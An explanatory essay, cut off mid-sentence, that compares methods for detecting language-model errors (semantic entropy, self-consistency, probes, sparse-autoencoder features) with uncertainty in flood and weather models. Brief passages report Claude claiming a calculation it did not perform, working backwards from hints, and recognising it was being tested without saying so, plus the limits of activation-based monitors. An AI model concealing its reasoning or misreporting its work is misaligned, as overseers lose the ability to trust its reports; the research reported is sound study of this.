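Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the year of the worst flood at a small gauge. Six answers mean 1975, three mean 1983 and one means 1991. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same year, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they meant ten different years. If the answers weren't grouped by meaning, ten differently worded answers would give 2.30 even if all ten meant 1975.

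This version calculates p by counting answers. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model gave to each answer, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

The grouping can go wrong. When the researchers asked a Llama 2 model for the launch date of a digital television service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

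Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79 across six models and five sets of questions, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, averaged 0.69. For longer texts, the researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

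Later results are mixed. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four small models on TriviaQA. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports results for more than one model on eight sets of questions, and the table gives those for Mistral 7B. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 data sets.

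| Test | Questions | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | five sets, averaged | 0.79 |
| Phillips and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the model |
| *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint* | eight sets, Mistral 7B only | 0.53 to 0.77, depending on the set |
| Li and colleagues | eight question-answering sets, averaged | 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model |
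| Li and colleagues | two sets of maths word problems, averaged | 0.51 to 0.62, depending on the model |

The low figures from Li and colleagues may partly reflect their set-up, since they took only five answers per question and included multiple-choice tests. But a method that needs much less computation, using only the probabilities of the words in a single answer, did better on their question-answering sets with all four models.

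An average score can also hide practical problems. With one of their models, Phillips and colleagues tried to keep the error rate on biomedical questions below 15% by having the system abstain whenever entropy was high, but they couldn't do so without refusing nearly every question. With another model, many answers, some right and some wrong, had an entropy close to 0, and no threshold can separate answers that have the same score.

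### An engineer's three ratings and a trial on sports leagues

An aerospace engineer has proposed that language models should report their limits as engineering models do. Wind-tunnel tests might show, for instance, that an aerodynamic model is accurate to within 5% between 0.7 and 0.85 times the speed of sound, and engineers treat its results outside that range with caution. The proposal rates each answer in three ways:

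- data density, or how much training text there is on the topic
- closeness, which combines whether the question falls within the range of that text and how near it is to known cases
- stability, or how little the answer changes when the question or the model changes slightly

Multiplying the three ratings gives an overall confidence. In the engineer's illustration, a question about wire for a 20-amp circuit gets 95% on each rating, or 86% overall. A question about whether certain symptoms mean Lyme disease gets 95%, 25% and 50%, or 12% overall.

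The engineer makes clear that the percentages are invented, and so far there is no way to obtain the first two. Studies of corpus density have measured something similar, but only for models with public training data. Multiplying the percentages is also valid only if the three weaknesses are independent. As the engineer concedes, sparse data probably cause much of the instability, so the product would count the same problem twice.

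Users can measure stability themselves, and the engineer did so in a follow-up trial with 640 questions. Half of them asked for the total playing time, in hours, of one season in one of eight sports leagues, from American football's NFL to Finnish women's basketball. No website lists this figure, so a model has to look up the number of games and do the arithmetic. Four models (Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast) answered with web search on, five times per league in each of two runs.

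For each set of five answers, the engineer calculated the average accuracy, counting an answer that was 10% off as 90% accurate. Stability was one minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. The R² values in the table are for a straight-line fit.

| Compared with average accuracy | Sets of five answers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 64 | 0.94 |
| Stability, after exclusions | 52 | 0.995 |
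| The model's stated confidence | 64 | 0.02 |

In one case, Gemini gave a figure for the Finnish league that was almost 30% wrong and said it was 90% confident.

The other 320 questions determined which sets were excluded. With web search off, each model was asked for the winning score in a league's final game for five different years. If it declined to answer for the league and season in question, the engineer left out that set of five, reasoning that the playing-time answer would depend on search results rather than training. This removed 12 of the 64 sets. One came from ChatGPT-5-mini, which had consistently guessed too many games for the Finnish league. The rule therefore removed a case in which consistent answers were misleading. It can't remove such cases for a model that always guesses, as Gemini did.

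The engineer developed the method on half the data and tested it on the other half, where the largest error in predicted accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. That test included a new model, Grok, but used the same leagues and questions, so it shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't show that it would hold for medicine or history. The stability formula also works only for numerical answers.

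A more serious weakness is that accuracy and stability come from the same five answers. Suppose the right figure is 1,000 hours:

| Five answers | Average accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| four of 1,000, one of 700 | 94% | 86% |
| four of 1,000, one of 400 | 88% | 70% |
| all 700 | 70% | 100% |

A single stray answer lowers both stability and accuracy, and the first three rows lie almost on a straight line. As long as most answers are right, the arithmetic alone will produce a high R². In this trial, 93% of the individual answers were more than 90% accurate, so the result mainly shows that cases like the last row were rare. A better test would calculate stability from five answers and accuracy from a sixth, on topics not used to develop the method.

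### Answers that are stable and wrong

A set of identical answers of 700 is like an initial-condition ensemble from a biased model. Each answer is the true value plus the same error and some random variation. Averaging repeated answers removes the random variation but leaves the shared error, and the spread measures only the random variation. For example, in the cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues, the five models trained without strong storms all underestimated Hurricane Lee.

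How well repeating a question exposes an error therefore depends on why the model is wrong. If the corpus lacks an arbitrary fact, the guesses will often differ, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Kalai's birthday. If the corpus repeats a myth, or the model extends a familiar pattern too far, the answers can agree perfectly. A model that treats runoff as rising in proportion to rain could answer "about 50% higher" ten times out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is meant for arbitrary errors and doesn't help with systematic ones.

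*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates self-consistent errors, where 15 further answers all meant the same as the wrong one, from other errors. Across four models, semantic entropy detected the other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the self-consistent ones with only 0.36 to 0.54. This gap follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is lowest when all the answers mean the same thing. The more informative finding is that self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent, or became slightly more so, as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore harder to detect by repeating the question.

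*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of confident errors persisted across ten repetitions, and that agreement was barely better than chance at detecting them (AUROC 0.52 and 0.54 for two models). But it included only answers to which the models had given a probability of at least 95%, so we would expect little variation.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected for a course, mostly by asking each question 50 times. Answers were more often correct when agreement was higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed on one of these questions, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. For a smaller model that reasoned step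 by step, the figure was 28%.

Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content. When Ding reordered the four options, the smaller model's accuracy on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%. The model also chose option D less often than chance in both orders. Shuffling the options between repetitions would reveal agreement that depends on position. Ding also notes that a few questions seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct, so 48% is somewhat too high.

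Newer models usually reason before they answer, and this has two opposite effects. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing any parameter. Each answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

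Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If a model's five wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15, then C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. The chance also rose on problems that the model got wrong both with and without reasoning. But reasoning made errors less common too. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. As a result, taking the most common answer helped about as much as it did without reasoning, relative to the room for improvement. The rise in this chance is the more worrying effect for a user who sees eight matching answers, because a reasoning model's mistakes look more like its correct answers.

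### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Asking another company's model could get round this, if that model makes different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, when random choice would give 13%.

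Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, as climate models do. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

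Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and students from different schools would also fall for the same ones. The answer key may also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

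Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline, estimated for each pair from the wrong answers of 36 other models. To find models that fail differently, they also took two models' replies to unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller the replies became when compressed together rather than separately. Pairs whose replies had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of questions, though the link was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

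Correlated errors limit how much voting can reduce the error rate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this limit for questions with two possible answers, assuming that each model answers according to a hidden score and that the scores are correlated between models. If every model is right 80% of the time and the correlation between scores is 0.5, adding models lowers the error rate of a majority vote from 20% towards 12%, but never below 12%. With independent models, the error rate would approach zero.

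*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The study describes this as the collective knowing the answer, which goes too far, because 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The comparison with the best model is also a little unfair to voting, since a user has to know beforehand which model is best.

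Tan and colleagues report a more hopeful figure. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose model A is wrong on 100 questions, and model B is right on 60 of those and gives A's wrong answer on 24 of the other 40. The models agree on 60% of their joint errors (24 of 40), but B contradicts A on 76 of A's 100 mistakes. Tan and colleagues also used questions without fixed options, which leave more ways to be wrong.

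Asking a second model is therefore worthwhile, mainly because it can reveal disagreements. If two chatbots give different figures for the record flow at the same gauge over the same period, at least one of them is wrong, however similar their training was. They may also agree on a wrong figure because both learned it from the same web page.

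## Evidence from inside the model

To tell whether two AI models agree because they are right or because they share a mistake, a user would need to know how they reached their answers. Hydrologists have a similar problem when a single model fits a river's flow record well. James Kirchner argued in 2006 that they should aim to get the right answers for the right reasons. They can check whether a model that gets the flow right also gets the snow cover, groundwater and soil moisture about right without having been fitted to those measurements.

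### Many parameter sets can fit one record

In *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis*, Beven (2006) argues that hydrologists should take equifinality more seriously, meaning the possibility that many different models fit the same data acceptably. Suppose every recorded storm in our valley began when the soil had room for 40 more millimetres of water. The table shows two parameter sets that agree on this but differ in how much water the soil can hold in total.

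| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity of the soil | 80 mm | 50 mm |
| Water already in the soil before each recorded storm | 40 mm | 10 mm |
| Runoff from a 60 mm storm | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| Runoff from a 90 mm storm | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| Runoff from a 90 mm storm after a drought has emptied the soil | 10 mm | 40 mm |

Both sets match every storm in the record, so withholding some of those storms for a test wouldn't distinguish them, but measuring the soil moisture before a storm would.

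Beven warns that modellers who search for a single best parameter set may avoid asking which models are acceptable and how uncertain they are. The alternative is to draw many sets at random, keep all those that perform acceptably and report the range of their predictions. In Beven's example, a soil acidification model has 12 varying parameters, and a set's score depends on whether the computed concentrations fall within acceptable limits. For the storm after the drought, our two sets give a range of 10 to 40 millimetres. The true value can still fall outside such a range if all the sets are used with the same wrong equation.

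### How far a physical law reaches

If 90 millimetres of rain fall and 50 run off, the other 40 must be in the soil, the plants or the air. This balance holds for a storm of any size, so a modeller can rely on it even for storms of a size never recorded. That is the main reason to trust a model that includes physical laws further beyond its data than a curve fitted to past flows.

Both parameter sets in the table conserve water perfectly, but they differ by 30 millimetres after the drought because where the water goes depends on the soil's capacity, which is a fitted number.

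Climate models are a similar mixture. They calculate winds and heat from well-tested laws, but most clouds are too small for their grids, so modellers represent clouds with approximate formulas and adjust some of the numbers to match today's climate. A flood model might calculate the water's speed from the slope of the river and a fitted number for the roughness of its bed. That number can work well while the river stays within its banks but be wrong once the water flows through hedges and gardens.

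### Accurate networks with implausible responses

A neural network has no separate soil or groundwater component to compare with measurements, but researchers can examine how its output responds to each input. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* did this for LSTMs, the type of network in the Swiss storm tests, on 672 catchments in the United States and Canada where the LSTMs predicted flow well. The researchers estimated how a brief rise in rain, temperature or potential evaporation (how much water the air could take up if the ground were wet) changed the simulated flow over time.

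In more than 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even without rain. Warm, dry weather should normally reduce flow because more water evaporates. In catchments fed mainly by snow, the networks treated potential evaporation as a cause of snowmelt. Temperature and potential evaporation usually rise together, so a network can fit the record with either, which is another case of equifinality. The difference would matter in a dry, windy cold spell, which can raise potential evaporation without melting any snow.

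Some of these odd responses may come from the test, because changing one input while holding the others fixed can create weather that rarely occurs, such as a hot day with no rise in potential evaporation. Still, the networks had passed ordinary accuracy tests, as had the Swiss network whose gates kept extra rain out of its memory.

### Tracing the steps behind an answer

For some questions, researchers can check whether a language model reached the right answer for the right reason. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found internal activity representing Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the answer depended on this intermediate step. They also found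 a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas.

In the same research, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hint. If the hint was right, the answer would also be right, but for a bad reason, which would have worried Kirchner.

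Tracing a prompt of only tens of words this way took a few hours of human effort and captured only a fraction of the model's computation. There may also be no steps to check, since a person's birthday can't be deduced from their name. Most research on detecting errors therefore looks for simpler signals that tend to accompany wrong answers.

### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to its n tokens:

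P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the probabilities gives long answers small products, so many methods use the average logarithm of the probabilities instead. Suppose a model writes "The highest flow was in 1975", with a probability of 0.3 for the year and nearly 1 for everything else. The product is about 0.3, which reflects the doubt about the year. But if the model was equally likely to start with "The peak flow", the product falls to about 0.15, although the year is no more doubtful. It falls because the probability measures how predictable the whole wording is, including the parts that don't affect the fact.

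Despite this problem, token probabilities detected wrong answers better than Zhang and colleagues' corpus counts did. They also did better than semantic entropy on Li and colleagues' question-answering sets. Using them doesn't require training a detector on labelled answers, so there are no training topics for a new question to fall outside. But a probability cut-off chosen on one topic may be wrong for another.

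Post-training can also weaken the link between probability and accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. A myth repeated in the training data can have a high probability before or after post-training.

### Stated confidence

A user can ask a model how sure it is, even if the model is a closed chatbot. In the trial on sports leagues, however, stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy.

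Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested a simpler version. They asked Google's open Gemma 2 models "Are you sure you know" a particular player, film, city or song, and compared the probabilities the models gave to "Yes" and "No". The 2-billion-parameter model tended to favour "Yes" even for names it had shown no knowledge of.

Newer models mostly did well when Jung and Gonen asked them whether invented terms existed, but that is easier than judging whether a particular fact is right.

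The link may be weak partly because a model can learn to talk about its knowledge separately from using it. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described carrying the 1, as people do. It had learned that explanation from text written by people, and a stated confidence of 90% might similarly reflect how people write about being sure.

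A river agency could measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If staff asked the model for a confidence with each answer about the agency's 200 gauge records, and only half of the "90%" answers were right, they would know to treat 90% as about 50% for similar gauges. They would have to repeat the test for another subject.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues also found a more direct signal of whether a model recognises a name. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks these numbers down into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as uncertainty or a particular city.

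They looked for features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names in four steps:

1. Ask the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name is known if the model gets at least two facts right and unknown if it gets them all wrong. Discard the rest.
2. For each feature, calculate the share of known names that activate it, minus the share of unknown names that do. (For an unknown-name feature, subtract the other way round.)
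3. Do this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and keep the feature's lowest score.
4. Choose the feature whose lowest score is highest.

If a feature is active for 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones, it scores 0.8 for players. But if it scores only 0.1 for songs, its overall score is 0.1. A feature that scores 0.6 for all four types would rank above it.

The top-ranked unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the model's knowledge cutoff.

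Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by changing them while the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer nearly every time, and removing the feature's direction from the model's parameters made it decline much less often than usual. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The researchers had to add about twice the model's normal total activity at that point, so the experiment shows that the feature can control refusals but not how much it normally contributes to them.

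A separate feature in a small chat model predicted errors before the model began its answer. It distinguished right from wrong answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

The known-name and unknown-name features respond to four types of name, but the researchers used all four to choose them, so this doesn't show that the features work on other topics. A stricter test would choose the features using players, films and cities and then try them on songs. Ferrando and colleagues give examples of the features responding to other types of name, which is encouraging but less informative than an error rate.

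### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Anthropic's researchers found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and worked out how they interact. The model declines to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known entity" features suppress this default, and the model answers "Basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, nothing suppresses the default, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

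The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The likely sequence is:

1. The name is familiar, so the known-entity features become active.
2. Those features suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model hasn't recalled any of Karpathy's papers.
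3. The model now has to write something, and a famous paper from the same field is a probable continuation.

The known-entity features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when the researchers asked about a less famous author.

A model's recognition of a name is therefore a poor guide to whether it can supply a particular fact, just as the number of documents that mention Dante doesn't show how many give his birthplace. A question about the Rhine's record flow at a tiny village could be especially risky, because the river is famous but the figure is obscure.

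The experiments leave part of the mechanism unexplained. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be very large to have an effect. *Abstention geometry*, a forum post about the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reports that the model's internal signal for whether a question has an answer is distinct from its tendency to abstain. A model could therefore have a good warning signal and still answer.

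### Classifiers trained on internal activity

Researchers can also let a program find the useful signals. They ask a model many questions with known answers, record its activations each time and label each answer right or wrong. Then they fit a classifier, often called a probe, such as:

estimated chance of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·h))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights, one per activation, and b is a fitted constant. The classifier measures how much the activations resemble those that accompanied wrong answers in its training data.

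The activations can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained to detect invented names and similar errors in one model's text also worked on text from other models. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, training the probe on text from a smaller Llama model changed its AUROC by no more than 0.02. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the text.

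*Grounding Probes* (2026) similarly uses a second model to detect statements that the supplied text doesn't support. An open model processes the answer, and a probe uses the open model's activations. The method can therefore check a closed chatbot, but it is more like getting a second opinion than examining how the chatbot produced its answer.

A second reader is probably less likely to notice a model's error on something it usually gets right. *HACK* (2025) studied errors that models make despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Probes trained on a model's own errors of this kind detected them better than probes trained on a general set of examples. In Calderon and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia facts, most of the best models' errors were failures to recall stored facts, so this difference could matter a lot.

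### Does the classifier itself extrapolate?

A probe is also a fitted model with its own applicability domain. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 4,096 activations at each layer for every token, so with 1,000 labelled answers, a linear classifier can almost always separate the right ones from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many different sets of weights will do this equally well but, like the two descriptions of the soil, can give different results on new cases. We can't tell from the training data alone which set will work on another subject.

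Probes and similar methods have mostly performed badly on new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that simple probes and advanced methods did little better than guessing on data unlike their training data, even when the new task was a similar kind of question answering. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), researchers trained two types of probe on two sets of questions, and neither worked reliably on a third.

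*ICR Probe* (2025) is a partial exception. It tracks how activations change from one layer to the next, and its AUROC stayed at 0.66 or above on datasets it hadn't been trained on. That is clearly better than guessing, but at 0.66 the method still misranks about one in three pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

A new set of questions often differs in more than its subject. The researchers who tested PEP suggest that their probes failed because the three sets had different answer formats and types of error. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) focuses on the subject, covering six fields of knowledge and five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a classifier on each field and tested it on all six. In every model, the classifiers did worse outside their own field. The researchers conclude that models use different neurons when they hallucinate about different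 subjects. Another possible explanation is that each classifier had partly learned to recognise features of its own field that happened to go with errors there.

That possibility also affects how well a probe appears to perform in an ordinary test. Suppose a test contains 100 summaries, of which 10 are wrong, and 100 descriptions of data tables, of which 60 are wrong. A classifier that recognises only the type of task, and gives every table description the same high risk and every summary the same low risk, has an AUROC of 0.77, even though it can't distinguish a good summary from a bad one. *Grounding Probes* reports a milder effect of this kind. The probe scored 0.894 on all tasks together, but only 0.859 when the researchers averaged its separate scores for each type of task.

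The remedy from environmental modelling is to leave out whole subjects, as Ploton and colleagues left out whole clusters of forest. A developer who wants to use a probe on legal questions should check that it works on law when trained only on other subjects, or else train it on labelled legal answers. *Grounding Probes* makes no claims about medicine, law or finance because it didn't test those fields. A developer could also measure how far a new question's activations are from those in the probe's training data and ignore the probe beyond a cut-off. The usual difficulty would be choosing a distance measure that reflects what matters for errors.

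### Monitors based on internal activity

Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain its models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

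*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer methods, which translates activations into ordinary language. The researchers train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers check important findings with other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the descriptions to find cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output.

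Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate their internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is mainly concerned with misconduct that a model doesn't reveal in writing, and how well the tools detect that may be a poor guide to how well they would detect an invented flow record.

People outside Anthropic can't read Claude's activations. But a river agency could run a closed chatbot's answers through an open model and train a probe on the open model's activations, using gauges with known records. It would then have to test the probe on rivers left out of the training data.

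## What has happened in real use

Unlike a designed test, real use brings conditions that nobody planned for, such as a heatwave hotter than any on record or a court ruling that changes how people vote. We can sort the results by whether the answer was outside the data and whether it was right.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the data | most everyday weather forecasts | an out-of-date rule about postal voting |
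| Outside the data | a proof of an unsolved maths problem | a forecast that falls short of record heat |

"Outside" means different things in these cases. Record heat is outside the range of past temperatures at that place. The proof is outside because no document contained it, although many textbooks contain the rules it follows from. The voting question counts as inside because many pages discuss postal voting, but the rule has changed since many of them appeared, so this is a case of non-stationarity.

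A list of errors can't show how risky it is to go outside the data. Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers 2% of 10,000 questions on well-covered topics and 40% of 500 questions on thinly covered ones. Each group produces 200 errors, so someone who collected only the errors might conclude that coverage doesn't matter, even though the error rate is 20 times higher on the thinly covered topics.

A full record of use can show how often each kind of question comes up, which a designed test can't. Sun and colleagues withheld strong cyclones from a weather model's training data and learned how that one gap affects its forecasts, but not how many of a forecaster's errors come from such gaps. Real use also tests the whole product, including its web search, and exposes it to changes that testers would not have thought of.

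The cases that reach the public are a biased selection, because companies announce successes and journalists look for failures. If a chatbot invents the record flow at a small river gauge and nobody checks it, the error goes unreported. Even experts who study single events can reach opposite conclusions. In a talk about their work on AI weather models, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) said that such models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than a physics-based model on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

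### Weather that broke records

Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check because measurements arrive within days. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues examined every record set in 2018 and 2020, rather than selected events. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into quarter-degree squares. For each square and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, and counted anything beyond those values as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can produce thousands of heat records because it covers many squares for several days.

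One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all the weather of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The gap was largest for forecasts a few days ahead.

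The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. A soft upper limit on the forecasts near the old record would produce this pattern. A forecast that stops at an old record of 38 degrees is 1 degree too low on a day that reaches 39 and 4 degrees too low on a day that reaches 42. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less.

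These records were outside the data only for their own locations. A temperature that is new for Siberia in June may be ordinary in Spain, and the AI models were trained on data from the whole planet, which may explain some of their successes. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar weather had produced extremes elsewhere. Like the proof, this is an example of an answer that was outside the data but right.

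The version of GraphCast used for 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, so some of the 2020 "records" may have been within the range of its training data, but it still did worse than HRES. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so a forecaster who took their agreement as confirmation would have been misled. They may have shared these errors because they were all trained on the same reconstruction of past weather.

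Testing only on days when a record was broken can favour a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms on other days don't count. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the models on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and weighed correct warnings against false alarms. HRES did better in both comparisons.

### A newer comparison with a different winner

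The three AI models each give a single forecast. An outside researcher quoted in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, calls them an "older generation". Newer AI models produce an ensemble of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on the heat of 2022. It compared them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, both as issued and after a standard statistical correction based on the ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019.

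| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every member | Typical error of the ensemble average on heat records |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the last three rows share one error range. The simple correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's disadvantage on these two measures, so much of that disadvantage probably came from a regular bias already visible in ordinary weather. The AI ensembles still did better on a score for the probability of a record three days ahead. They improved on the uncorrected physics-based ensemble by 21% and 24%, compared with 14% for the corrected one.

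Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because the older AI models learned to predict an average, while HRES gives one possible outcome. Suppose the same conditions lead to 36 degrees nine times out of ten and to 42 degrees the tenth time. The average is 36.6, so a model that predicts averages will never forecast 42, while a model that picks one outcome according to these odds will forecast it about one time in ten.

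This explains why the older AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't explain their larger errors. On the days that reach 42, the average is wrong by 5.4 degrees. The random pick is right one time in ten and wrong by 6 degrees otherwise, for a root-mean-square error of 5.7, so it does slightly worse than the average on those days too. HRES must have had some other advantage over the older AI models, such as its finer grid.

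The new result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's own analysis of each day's weather, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. Zhang and colleagues mainly used a reconstruction that contains 622,799. Only 317,268 records appear in both, so whether a case counts as outside the data often depends on the source. Measured against the reconstruction, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead, and for some forecasts the physics-based ensemble did better. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles did better again, though by less than in the table. They missed 50% to 52% of the stations' records entirely, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

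The newer study covers only heat, in a single year. It gives good reason to think AI ensembles now forecast record heat at least as well as the physics-based ensemble did in 2022. It doesn't overturn the earlier findings about cold and wind, and neither study covers record rain, which matters most for floods.

### How often language models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models do when they can't answer a question correctly. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer like a name, a date or a number. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another language model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

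The test's "hallucination rate" is

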